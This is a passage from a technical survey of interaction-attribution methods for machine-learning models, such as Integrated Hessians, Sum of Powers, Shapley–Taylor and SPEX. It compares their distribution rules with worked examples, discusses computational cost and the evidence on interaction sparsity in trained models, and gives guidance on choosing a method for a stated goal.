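The leak can even reverse the sign of an interaction. At the input (1, 1), the function x₁x₂ − 1.1x₁²x₂ has a pair synergy of −0.1 and no other synergies. Integrated Hessians assigns the pair 1/2 − 1.1 × 4/9, or about +0.01, because it moves a larger share of the negative term than of the positive term to the single features.

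Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the method in the same way as Recursive Shapley. *Augmented Integrated Hessians* assigns every synergy of at most k features to its own group and applies Integrated Hessians only to what remains:

IH*_T(F) = φ_T(F) + IH_T(F − Σ φ_S(F)), where the sum runs over all groups S of at most k features, including the empty one.

For a pair at order 2, this simplifies to

IH*_{i,j}(F) = φ_{i,j}(F) + IH_{i,j}(F) − IH_{i,j}(F with all other features at baseline).

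One therefore needs the pair's synergy, which takes four model outputs, and two runs of Integrated Hessians.

### Sum of Powers

The augmented method still gives single features a part of every synergy that is too large to report. *Sum of Powers*, from the same paper, is top-distributing, so it gives such a synergy only to groups of exactly k features. If a monomial has s features, and s is greater than k, a group T of k of them gets

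[Σ mᵢ] / [C(s − 1, k − 1) · |m|] of the monomial, where the sum runs over the features i in T.

A monomial of at most k features goes entirely to its own group.

The appendix to the paper constructs the method for k of at least 2 by combining Integrated Gradients with the Shapley–Taylor index. Groups of fewer than k features get their synergies. For a group S of exactly k features:

1. Choose a feature i in S and compute its Integrated Gradients score as a function of the input.
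2. Hold i at its input value and apply the Shapley–Taylor index of order k − 1 to this function, with the other features as players. Take the score of S without i.
3. Repeat for every feature in S and add up the results.

For a monomial, step 1 gives feature i the share mᵢ/|m|. Step 2 divides this share equally among the C(s − 1, k − 1) groups of k − 1 partners that i could have. Adding over the members of S gives the formula.

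At order 2, step 2 is an ordinary Shapley value. For example, the last term of the running example, 2x₁x₂x₃², has a value of 12, which Integrated Gradients divides into 3, 3 and 6 for features 1, 2 and 3. The Shapley value then splits each feature's score equally between the two pairs that contain it. Feature 1 contributes 1.5 each to {1, 2} and {1, 3}, feature 2 contributes 1.5 each to {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and feature 3 contributes 3 each to {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The totals are 3 for {1, 2} and 4.5 for each of the other pairs.

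The table gives the order-2 scores for the whole example, F = 3x₁ + x₁²x₂ + 2x₁x₂x₃², with baseline zero and input (2, 3, 1).

| Method | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 12.08 | 2.08 | 3 | 6.83 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | 6.75 | 0.75 | 3 | 13.5 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Sum of Powers | 6 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 30 |
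| Shapley–Taylor | 6 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 30 |

Feature 1's own effect is 6, but Integrated Hessians assigns it twice that. The augmented version gives the 12 from x₁²x₂ back to the pair {1, 2}, but still assigns 4.5 of the three-feature synergy to single features. Sum of Powers and Shapley–Taylor differ only in how they divide that synergy among the pairs.

The two gradient-based methods differ much more at larger powers. For x₁^100·x₂x₃, augmented Integrated Hessians assigns 96% of the output to feature 1 alone, although all three features must be present for the output to change. Sum of Powers assigns 49.5% each to {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and 1% to {2, 3}.

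Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that linearity, continuity and the rule for monomials determine each of the three gradient-based methods. Their continuity axiom needs the same repair as for Integrated Gradients. For Integrated Hessians of order k, the repaired axiom must cover derivatives up to order k, while for Sum of Powers first derivatives are enough. These theorems don't favour one rule over another. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn leave open whether some other rule, such as one with softmax weights, would be better.

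### Do exact first-order totals excuse the leak?

Janizek and colleagues offer two readings of their scores. The first is the joint contribution of two features to the output, but the scores do not measure this, as the example x₁x₂ shows. The second is how much feature j contributes to the *score* of feature i. Under this reading, the quarter of x₁x₂ assigned to feature 1 alone is correct, because feature 1's score is x₁x₂/2 and depends on both features equally.

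In May 2026 Baniecki and colleagues proved that any recursive method decomposes its own first-order scores exactly if those scores satisfy completeness, which supports the second reading. The decomposition is exact because the second step divides the whole of each first-order score among the features. In the running example, feature 1 has 12.08 by itself plus 3.42 and 1.5, the halves of its two pair scores. These add up to 17, its Integrated Gradients score.

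But Sum of Powers has the same property and does not leak. Baniecki and colleagues show this with their *meta-attributions*, which extend their repair of Recursive Shapley, where feature i stays present while the others share its score, to any attribution method. Applied to Integrated Gradients, this gives Sum of Powers of order 2, except that it keeps the two directions of each pair apart:

| Score of | Method | Own part | Due to 1 | Due to 2 | Due to 3 | Total |
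|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | Integrated Hessians | 12.08 | – | 3.42 | 1.5 | 17 |
| Feature 1 | Meta-attribution | 6 | – | 9.5 | 1.5 | 17 |
| Feature 2 | Integrated Hessians | 2.08 | 3.42 | – | 1.5 | 7 |
| Feature 2 | Meta-attribution | 0 | 5.5 | – | 1.5 | 7 |
| Feature 3 | Integrated Hessians | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – | 6 |
| Feature 3 | Meta-attribution | 0 | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |

Exact totals are therefore no reason to prefer Integrated Hessians to Sum of Powers or Shapley–Taylor. Shapley–Taylor also links interactions to attributions, since its scores decompose the Shapley value in the same way, although Janizek and colleagues thought that only Integrated Hessians made this link.

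Reporting both directions of an interaction adds information when the attribution method treats the members of a synergy differently. For example, feature 2 accounts for 9.5 of feature 1's score, while feature 1 accounts for 5.5 of feature 2's. If the underlying method is the Shapley value, the two directions are always equal.

Meta-attributions also have the same faults as the method they are built from. For x₁ + x₁x₂², Gradient×Input counts the interaction x₁x₂² three times, once for feature 1 and twice for feature 2, and its meta-attributions add up to the same excessive total.

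Baniecki and colleagues also found the leak in a trained model, a simple transformer that adds integers. A minus sign should have no effect until a number follows it. Integrated Hessians still gave the sign its own score, while the meta-attributions assigned the sign's effect to its combination with the number.

### Is Shapley–Taylor an approximation of Integrated Hessians?

The Shapley–Taylor index of order 2 and Integrated Hessians (IH) divide the function x₁x₂ differently. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Shapley–Taylor gives 1 to the pair and nothing to the single features, while IH gives ½ to the pair and ¼ to each feature. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because two features allow only four combinations of baseline and input values, and the index uses all of them. This result conflicts with Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey, which describes the index as "a coalition-sampling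 approximation of the IH continuous integral".

The two methods still disagree if we divide each feature's movement into M small steps and let M grow, although the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients do agree in that limit. For x₁x₂, the steps form M² small products, each with one step from feature 1 and one from feature 2. Shapley–Taylor gives every product to its own pair of steps, so {1, 2} gets the whole output for every M.

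Integrated Hessians corresponds more closely to Recursive Shapley, which also divides x₁x₂ into ½, ¼ and ¼. Shapley–Taylor corresponds to Sum of Powers. Sarpong and Commey also cite Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper as proof that Integrated Hessians is unique, but that theorem is about how many points are needed to approximate the integral.

### Second derivatives in ReLU networks

A network with ReLU units is piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are zero inside each linear piece and do not exist at the kinks between pieces. The slopes change only at the kinks, which have no width, so a numerical integral of the second derivatives misses these changes.

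On the unit square, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) rises from 0 to 1 only if both features are present, so the pair has a synergy of 1. If we set the second derivatives to zero, Integrated Hessians gives the pair 0 and each feature about 0.15. The scores add up to about 0.31 instead of 1, so completeness fails.

Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with softplus, which again approaches ReLU as α grows. (They print its exponential as e^(−αz), which would make the function fall as z rises.) The network needs no retraining. In the example, the scores again add up to 1, and the pair's score is 0.12 for α = 1 and 0.34 for α = 10, approaching 0.35 as α grows. The replacement supplies the missing second derivatives, but part of the interaction is still assigned to single features.

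Janizek and colleagues cite a proof by Dombrowski and colleagues that softplus barely changes a network's outputs and first-order attributions. The proof does not guarantee the same for interactions. With α = 1, the smoothed function in the example has a pair synergy of only 0.24.

They nevertheless see an advantage in more smoothing, because it makes the integral easier to approximate. For a network with one softplus unit, they show that the number of points needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to α² and to the number of features. (One step of the printed proof drops a factor, but the bound holds if one counts the points along each of the two integrals.) In their tests on random networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers, using α = 1, 5, 10 and 20, a smaller α meant that fewer points were needed for the scores to add up to the output change. But these tests measure accuracy for the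 smoothed network, and α = 1 may smooth away the interaction one is looking for.

Smoothing less does not always help either. With baseline (0, 0) and non-negative features, min(x₁, x₂) is a pure interaction, and at the input (1, 3) it equals 1. The function can be written as x₂ − max(0, x₂ − x₁), and replacing the ReLU with softplus gives the pair a score of 0.24 for α = 10 and 0.05 for α = 100. The score approaches zero as α grows because the straight line from the baseline to the input touches the kink only at the baseline, where the method gives the second derivative no weight. In the limit, the method attributes the whole output to feature 1 alone.

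Sum of Powers gives the whole output to the pair. It also needs no smoothing here, since it uses only first derivatives and the model's outputs at mixed points. However, it requires Integrated Gradients scores for many combinations of present and absent features.

### What the experiments tested

The 2021 experiments compared Integrated Hessians with six other methods: the Shapley interaction index, Shapley–Taylor, and four heuristics. The heuristics included second derivatives evaluated only at the input and Neural Interaction Detection, which estimates interactions from the weights of a network's first layer.

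To compare speed, Janizek and colleagues computed all pair scores for 1,000 inputs to five-layer networks with 128 units per layer and 5, 50 or 500 features. With 500 features, sampling the Shapley interaction index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours, even with 200 samples per score. Integrated Hessians was much faster because graphics processors can compute second derivatives in parallel, but they noted in the 2020 preprint that it was slower than its rivals for small numbers of features. They usually needed about 50 points for the integral, and never more than 300.

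Janizek and colleagues compared the methods' accuracy on simulated data with ten independent, normally distributed features. The label was a weighted sum of 20 interactions between randomly chosen pairs. The test had five versions, in which the interaction was a product, a maximum, a minimum, the hyperbolic tangent of a sum, or the cosine of a sum. A three-layer network learned the label almost perfectly. Each method then ranked the pairs for every input. They multiplied the top-ranked interactions in the labels by random noise, retrained the network and measured how fast its error grew. A method that finds the strongest interactions first should make the error grow fastest.

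Integrated Hessians beat all the heuristics in all five versions and matched the two Shapley indices. But the test could not reveal the leak, because it used only the ranking of the pairs. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Hessians gives each pair half of its product term, so it ranks the products in the same order as Shapley–Taylor does. The labels also contained no interactions among three or more features, where the choice of distribution rule matters most.

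In a simulation with product interactions, averaging the scores over many baselines detected them better than using any single baseline, and baselines from the training data worked best. Janizek and colleagues call this averaged version *Expected Hessians*. They also checked that the scores depend on what the network has learned. Scores from a network with random weights, or from one trained on shuffled labels, had no rank correlation with the original scores.

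Their applications use the signs of the scores more than their sizes. In the phrase "painfully funny", the language model DistilBERT showed a strong positive interaction between the two words, although "painfully" had a negative score of its own. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", each adjective interacted negatively with "movie" but positively with the other adjectives. The likely reason is saturation, because the model was already 99.8% confident that "a bad movie" is negative and each further adjective could add little.

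They also trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how patients' leukaemia cells responded to pairs of drugs. The drug Venetoclax had the highest first-order importance, but its effect varied from sample to sample. Part of the variation came from a negative interaction with Artemisinin. Additional data confirmed this interaction (p = 0.0002), which was more negative in patients with higher activity in a group of cancer genes.

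Butler and colleagues tested higher orders on a function with a known formula:

3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈.

They fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible regression model, to 500 noisy observations and computed scores up to third order. The non-zero scores matched the pairs and triples in the formula. The sizes of the scores should be interpreted more carefully, because with baseline zero and every feature at 1, the exact second-order rule gives feature 6 an individual score of 1/4 + 1/9, or about 0.36, although it has no effect alone.

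They also explained the predicted prices of three houses in Taipei. Distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act jointly in all three. Their model used a logit link, which is nonlinear, so some of these interactions may come from the output scale.

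## How large synergies are in trained models, and what it costs to find them

Complete interaction methods that pass the baseline test can disagree only if a model has synergies of more than k features, so how much the choice of method matters depends on how large those synergies are in trained models. Researchers can't measure these synergies exactly in most models, so they estimate them or restrict the search.

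### Counting evaluations

Computing every synergy requires the model's output at all 2ⁿ mixed points. Computing the synergies of single features and pairs requires only the outputs at the baseline and at the points where one or two features are set to their input values and the rest stay at the baseline.

| Features | All synergies | Up to triples | Up to pairs | Integrated Hessians, 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
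| 10 | 1,024 outputs | 176 outputs | 56 outputs | 500 rows |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 4,526 | 466 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 166,751 | 5,051 | 5,000 |

At 1,000 evaluations a second, computing the full account takes 12 days for 30 features and about 4 × 10¹⁹ years for 100. Large models are much slower. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) switched off parts of a language model and measured its accuracy on 120 questions. Each measurement took 1.7 seconds on one H100 graphics processor, so 5,000 took about two and a half hours.

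After computing the pair synergies, we can find the total of all larger synergies from one more output, at the full input. In the running example, the single features and pairs account for 18 of the 30, which leaves 12. A remainder of zero would not rule out larger synergies, because they can cancel. Computing the pair synergies also requires running the model on strange inputs. For a text of 100 words, each pair is tested with two words and 98 masks. This shortcut does not work for the pair scores of Shapley–Taylor or Faith-Shap, because those scores include shares of the larger synergies.

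Gradient-based methods avoid the exponential growth. Integrated Gradients usually takes 20 to 300 gradients, each of which covers all features at once. Integrated Hessians takes all n rows of the Hessian at about 50 points, and each row takes a few times as much computation as one model evaluation. With 100 features, it therefore takes at least as much computation as finding the pair synergies exactly. With 500 features, it takes 25,000 rows, while the exact pair synergies take 125,251 model outputs. But Integrated Hessians scores don't show how much of the output change comes from synergies among three or more features.

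### Sampling the mixed points

*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2023) estimates interaction scores from a random sample of mixed points. It relies on a rearrangement of the formulas. The Shapley interaction index, for example, averages alternating sums of outputs, and each output appears exactly once in the score of each group. Its weight depends only on how many features are present and how many of them belong to the group. One evaluation can therefore update the scores of all groups:

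1. Subtract the baseline output from every output.
2. Evaluate the model at all mixed points with very few or very many features present. There are few of these points, and their weights are large.
3. Draw points at random from the rest, with known probabilities.
4. For each group, multiply each sampled output by its weight, divide by the probability of drawing that point, and average the results. Add the exact part from step 2.

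Dividing by the probability makes the estimate correct on average. For the pair {1, 2} in the running example, every output has a weight of ½ or −½, and the exact index is 18. If we skip step 2 and draw each of the eight points with probability 1/8, a single draw gives 120 for one point, 72 for another, −24 for two, and 0 for the other four. These values average 18, but they vary so much that reducing the standard error to 1 takes about 2,300 draws. Sampling is unnecessary with only eight points, but the example shows why the estimate is noisy. The method adds and subtracts whole outputs, which are often much larger than the interaction.

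Estimates are noisier for larger groups. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) bounds the variance of this kind of estimate when all group sizes are equally likely. For groups of s ≥ 2 features out of n, the bound is proportional to n^(s−1) divided by the number of samples. With 100 features, triples may therefore need 100 times as many evaluations as pairs.

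SHAP-IQ needs no assumption about the model. It works for any linear and symmetric index that gives irrelevant features no interactions, although for Faith-Shap it can estimate only the interactions of groups of exactly k features. The SHAP-IQ paper tests the method on a language model with 14 words per review and an image classifier with 14 regions per image, using up to 16,384 evaluations, enough to cover all 2¹⁴ mixed points. For the Shapley interaction index and Shapley–Taylor, SHAP-IQ was more accurate than sampling random orders. For Faith-Shap, fitting a regression to the sampled outputs worked better than SHAP-IQ on the language model but worse on a synthetic model with 30 features.

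### Searching for a few large terms

Sparse-recovery methods assume that a small number of terms accounts for nearly all of the output's variation. These terms are usually *Fourier coefficients* rather than synergies. A group's coefficient is the average of the output over all mixed points, with the output's sign flipped at points where an odd number of the group's features are present. In the running example, {1, 2} has a coefficient of 4.5, {1, 2, 3} has −1.5, and {2, 3} has 1.5 even though its synergy is zero.

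Kang and colleagues prefer these coefficients because averaging reduces noise. A synergy of s features is an alternating sum of 2^s outputs, so if the outputs have independent errors of equal size, the typical error in a ten-feature synergy is 32 times that in a single output.

The SPEX algorithm chooses masks that combine the coefficients into sums, each covering many groups of features. If only one coefficient in a sum is large, switching a chosen set of features reverses the sum's sign whenever that coefficient's group contains an odd number of them. Each switch therefore gives one bit of information about the group's members. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, of the kind used for noisy communication links, to choose which sets to switch and to identify the group even if a few bits are wrong. It then subtracts that group's coefficient from the other sums and searches again. In the experiments,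 it was set to look for groups of up to about five features.

ProxySPEX replaces the code with a standard machine-learning model:

1. Draw masks at random and record the model's output for each. In most of the experiments, the number of masks was between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features.
2. Train *gradient boosted trees*, a sum of many small decision trees, to predict the output from the list of features present.
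3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly.
4. Keep the largest coefficients and, if it improves the predictions, re-estimate them by regression.
5. Convert them into synergies or the scores of any chosen index.

On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the evaluations. It also assumes that the coefficients are *hierarchical*, meaning that a group with a large coefficient has subgroups with large coefficients. Boosted trees find such groups easily. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues tested this assumption on 20 inputs from each task. They listed the groups with the largest coefficients, and more than 80% of the subgroups formed by removing one feature from a listed group were also on the list. When they built a function from ten groups of five features whose subgroups did not have large coefficients, the trees performed poorly.

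The hierarchy can appear even when small groups have no synergies of their own. A single synergy of three features produces eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the three, including the empty one. This spectrum is perfectly hierarchical, even though no single feature or pair has any effect on its own.

### Exact scores for trees and tensor networks

For decision trees, one can compute the scores exactly, without sampling. Each leaf contributes its value only if certain features are at their input values and certain others are at their baseline values. Suppose a leaf adds 5 when feature 1 is at its input value and feature 2 is at its baseline value. Its synergies are 5 for {1} and −5 for {1, 2}. A leaf has synergies only among the features that the tree tests on the path to it.

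A tree that tests at most d features on any path has no synergy of more than d features, and neither does a sum of such trees. If each path tests at most two features, n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all give the same scores at order 2. The XGBoost library allows up to six tests per path by default, so its models can have synergies of up to six features.

Thies and colleagues compute any of these indices for a tree model, and scoring each group takes time proportional to the number of nodes. Earlier methods computed the Fourier coefficients first, which can take time proportional to 4^d. For other models, their method ProxySHAP trains boosted trees on sampled outputs, as ProxySPEX does, and computes the trees' scores exactly. It can then use sampling to estimate the scores of the error the trees leave. They recommend this correction when there are fewer than 30 features or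 when the number of samples is far above n^(k−1), because otherwise it can add more noise than it removes.

Across 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and a leading regression method. The correct scores were computed by brute force only for up to 25 features. The tests on larger tables used tree models, which may favour a tree-based method like ProxySHAP, though it also did well on other kinds of model.

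*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) uses a different substitute, a *tensor network*, which stores a huge table of numbers as a chain or tree of small tables. The table holds a coefficient for each of the 2ⁿ products of features. This substitute can be evaluated with features partly present, to a degree t. In the running example, feature 1 contributes 6 + 12t + 12t² when the other features are present to degree t. Evaluating this contribution at three values of t is enough to find the three coefficients, and averaging it over t from 0 to 1 again gives the Shapley value of 16.

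For n features, each Shapley value takes 2n evaluations of the substitute and each pair score takes 4(n − 1). On standard tabular datasets, this was 25 to 1,000 times faster than the same regression method, at similar accuracy. The results are exact only for the substitute. If its output is within ε of the real model's at every mixed point, the Shapley values are off by at most 2ε and interactions of order k by at most 2^k·ε. Nobody can check this condition at all 2ⁿ points, so in practice ε is an estimate.

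The Python package shapiq computes many indices exactly and can convert a list of synergies into the scores of any of them. With 15 features, 32,768 evaluations are enough to compute all the synergies and check whether the indices disagree.

### How much do low orders explain?

Kang and colleagues made the most detailed measurements. They masked random sets of words or sentences and measured how much of the variance in the model's output each kind of explanation reproduced (R², where 1 is a perfect fit). The first three columns of results in the table use regressions on groups of at most one, two and three features, respectively. DistilBERT, a small language model, rated film reviews. Llama-3.2-3B answered questions about several articles (HotpotQA) or a single paragraph (DROP). Dashes mark cases with too many groups to fit a regression.

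| Task | Features | Singles | Up to pairs | Up to triples | SPEX | Terms in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | 0.93 | 150 |
| Reviews | 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | – | 0.76 | 100 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | 0.71 | 82 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 108 |
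| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | 0.63 | 73 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | 0.58 | 77 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | – | 0.55 | 36 |

SPEX used about 16,000 to 43,000 evaluations per input. For short reviews, pairs explain almost all the variance. For question answering on HotpotQA, pairs leave 37% of the variance unexplained and triples leave 23%, even with 15 or fewer sentences. This makes sense because HotpotQA questions require combining facts from different articles. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

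As the reviews get longer, SPEX finds fewer terms and its fit gets worse, probably because the number of evaluations grows much more slowly than the number of groups. The drop in terms does not mean that models treat long texts more simply. For the shortest reviews, where SPEX could sample most or all of the mixed points, it kept an average of 37% of all possible coefficients, which is hardly sparse.

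A second-order fit can also be good even though it omits a large synergy. In the running example, the best such fit to the eight outputs, with all mixed points weighted equally, has an R² of 0.98, yet the three-feature synergy is 12 out of 30. The fit compensates by giving the pairs scores of 18, 6 and 6, when their synergies are 12, 0 and 0. R² can stay high because a synergy affects the output only when all its features are present, which for ten features happens in one random mask out of 1,024. A ten-feature synergy of size 1 produces about 1/256 as much variance as a single feature of the same size. So an R² of 0.96 for pairs is compatible with synergies among three or more features that account for much more than 4% of the output change.

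Random masks also rarely leave a text close to the original. For a 256-word review, about 95% of masks keep between 112 and 144 words. The fits therefore describe how the model handles half-erased reviews, but the user wants an explanation of the complete review.

The evidence for images is similar, but there is less of it. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, using 60 to 85 image patches and words as features. About 200 Fourier coefficients reproduced its output as well as a much longer list did. In a case study by Kang and colleagues, a model described a picture as a dog playing with a basketball. Patches of the dog interacted positively with patches of the ball, but negatively with each other because they were partly redundant.

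For tabular models, the benchmark of Thies and colleagues measures how accurately estimators recover the scores, not how large the high-order synergies are. In tree models, the depth of the trees limits how many features can take part in a synergy.

### Do networks encode only a few interactions?

The strongest claim is that trained networks generally rely on a small set of interactions. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which also compared the fourteen attribution methods, argues this in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026). They examined image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and a network that recognises three-dimensional shapes. For each input, they chose nine or ten features and computed the model's output at every mixed point.

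They describe the outputs with two kinds of terms. An AND term contributes when all features of a group are present, as a synergy does, and an OR term contributes when at least one is present. Ten features allow 2,048 terms, but on average only 10 to 79 of them, depending on the model, exceeded a small threshold. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs with an R² of 0.997.

These counts are of AND and OR terms, not synergies. There are twice as many possible terms as outputs, so many different combinations of terms fit equally well. The method picks one that minimises the total size of the terms, which favours short lists. One OR term for ten features is equivalent to 1,023 synergies, each of size 1 or −1. A short AND–OR list therefore describes the outputs compactly, but it does not imply that most synergies are small.

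The close match to the network is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a full list of terms reproduces any network's outputs by construction, as the derivation in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) shows. The only empirical finding is that the list can be short. The same paper notes that small noise in the outputs can strongly affect high-order interactions, so the group removes some of the noise during fitting. In the 2026 experiments, each output may deviate by 2% of the average output change. A ten-feature synergy combines 1,024 outputs, so these deviations could shift it by up to 20 times the average output change.

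For images, Zhang and colleagues used the ten regions with the highest average activation, masking them in an early layer of the network and leaving the other regions unmasked. For text, they selected meaningful phrases by hand. Their results therefore don't measure how many interactions there are among all pixels or words.

They also offer a theoretical explanation for sparsity, which requires that the average output rise, and rise smoothly, as more features become present. But these averages depend only on the sum of the synergies at each size. Pair synergies that cancel, as in the earlier comparison of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ with x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, don't affect the averages, and a model with many features can have many of them. The bound on the number of terms therefore includes a factor for how much the terms cancel. Zhang and colleagues measured this factor and found moderate cancellation, but did not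 derive it, so the two conditions alone don't imply sparsity.

They have better evidence that the terms reflect something the networks have learned. For 50 photographs of people with glasses, a list of 100 terms covered 83% of the large terms found in individual photographs. They also trained two networks on separate halves of an image dataset. More than 70% of the single-feature effects in one network also appeared in the other, compared with about a third of the six-feature effects. Early in training, most effects came from single features and pairs. The effects of larger groups grew stronger later, as the network began to overfit. This suggests that the choice of index matters most in overfitted models.

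### What on–off masks leave out

All these results depend on the baseline, the value that replaces a missing feature. The studies substitute a special token for a word, blur or blank out an image patch, or move the points of a shape to its centre. The number of synergies can change with the baseline. For example, the product of ten features, each with an input value of 2, has one synergy if every baseline value is 0 but 1,023 if every baseline value is 1. But a limit on how many features can interact at once, such as the depth of a tree, holds for every baseline.

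Most of the tests also measure synergies at one input at a time, but a synergy that is zero at one input can be large at another. Fumagalli and colleagues define a global measure instead. For independent features, it is the variance of a group's functional ANOVA term.

Masks switch features fully on or off, even when the features are continuous, like the brightness of a pixel. Take the function x₁x₂ − x₁²x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Its output is zero for all four on/off combinations, so a test with masks finds no synergy, and the Shapley value gives both features zero. But the output rises and falls again between the baseline and the input, and Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 a score of −1/6 and feature 2 a score of 1/6. Even a complete set of masked outputs is therefore not enough to tell whether gradient-based methods will agree with mask-based ones.

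## Choosing a method for a stated goal

Masks and gradients can give different results for the same model, so the choice between them depends on what the explanation is for. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that one method is best for every purpose, because some axioms conflict and different combinations single out different methods. They recommend choosing by context, as economists do with cost-sharing rules. Some methods are still better than others for a given purpose. For example, anyone who wants to see a pair's synergy undivided has no reason to use plain Recursive Shapley or Integrated Hessians instead of the augmented versions.

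### Four decisions

The first choice is what counts as an absent feature, because this determines the synergies, and later choices only divide them. A fixed baseline suits a comparison with a particular case, and marginal removal suits a comparison with typical cases. Conditional removal suits asking what can be inferred about the output from a feature's value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn warn that some models may have no baseline that represents absence, which may make baseline methods unsuitable for them.

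Fumagalli and colleagues show how much this decision can matter. They fitted a model to the function 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and included a fourth feature that has no influence on it. When all features had a correlation of 0.9, conditional removal gave the fourth feature about as large an individual effect as each of the other three. The correlation made no difference under baseline removal.

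Scores for single features are enough to rank them, but not to find out which ones work together. For a group of features, one must also choose whether to measure its synergy or its *joint effect*, which is the whole change in the model's output from switching the group on. The joint effect is more useful when the features make up one thing, such as the pixels of a single object.

**How large should the largest group be?** Increasing the maximum group size, k, leaves fewer synergies to divide but makes the explanation longer. If the model has no synergies of more than k features, the next decision makes no difference for complete methods that pass the baseline test.

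**How should the method divide larger synergies?** This is the choice of distribution rule.

The practitioner guide by Fumagalli and colleagues also has four questions. Three overlap with these decisions: whether to report individual effects, joint effects or interactions; how to remove features; and whether larger synergies should influence a score fully, partly or not at all. The fourth is whether to explain one prediction or the model's general behaviour. For general behaviour, one can measure how much the features contribute to the variance of the output or to the accuracy of the predictions. In a model of Californian house prices, median income explained almost none of the variance by itself but had a strong effect through interactions, particularly with latitude and longitude.

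Larger synergies partly influence the scores in Shapley–Taylor, n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap, so the guide is not enough to choose among them. That choice requires comparing their distribution rules.

### Matching goals to distribution rules

For the model x₁x₂ + 6x₃²x₄x₅, with baseline zero and every feature at 1, the synergies are 1 for {1, 2} and 6 for {3, 4, 5}. The table shows how methods of order 2 divide the 6. The scores of {5} and {3, 5} equal those of {4} and {3, 4}, respectively.

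| Method | {3} | {4} | {1, 2} | {3, 4} | {4, 5} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Augmented Recursive Shapley | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

To search for strong groups of exactly k features, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest a top-distributing method, such as Shapley–Taylor or Sum of Powers. These methods assign all of a large synergy to groups of size k, so the groups involved in it stand out. They are the wrong choice for finding out what two features do by themselves. For example, features 3 and 4 do nothing without feature 5, yet their pair outranks {1, 2}. To find out what a pair does by itself, it is better to compute the pair synergies directly.

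An augmented recursive method suits a survey of all groups up to size k because it gives every large synergy some weight at each size from 1 to k. Features 3, 4 and 5 therefore appear both as single features and in pairs. This weighting also makes the method wrong for measuring what a feature does alone, since feature 3 scores 0.67 but has no effect alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer both recommendations as suggestions and do not test them on a task.

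Faith-Shap is the natural choice for predicting the model's output on masked inputs, because its scores are the best fit to those outputs. When only features 3 and 4 are present, the output is 0. Faith-Shap predicts −1 − 1 + 3 = 1, while Shapley–Taylor predicts 2 and augmented Recursive Shapley predicts 2.67. But Faith-Shap is the wrong choice for judging whether a single feature raises or lowers the output. It gives feature 3 a score of −1, although switching that feature on never lowers the output. Its fit also gives the most weight to masks that remove almost nothing or almost everything. If all masks are equally likely, an unweighted regression predicts better on average.

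With few features, the synergy function gives a full account and leaves nothing to divide, but it is unsuitable for measuring how two features interact in the actual input. For example, the synergy of {3, 4} is 0, although their interaction when feature 5 is present is 6.

Gradient-based methods credit features by how strongly the output depends on them between baseline and input. Integrated Gradients assigns 3 of the 6 to feature 3, which is squared, and 1.5 each to features 4 and 5. Sum of Powers applies the same idea to pairs. These methods are the wrong choice for finding which features are necessary, because removing any of the three eliminates the whole 6. They are also a poor choice if the features' scales are arbitrary.

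### When complete scores are no better than guessing

Another common goal is to predict how the output responds when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. A rejected applicant may ask whether a smaller loan would help, and a hospital may ask whether its X-ray model reacts to a watermark. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that complete and linear attributions can do no better than guessing at such questions. Their theorem has three conditions:

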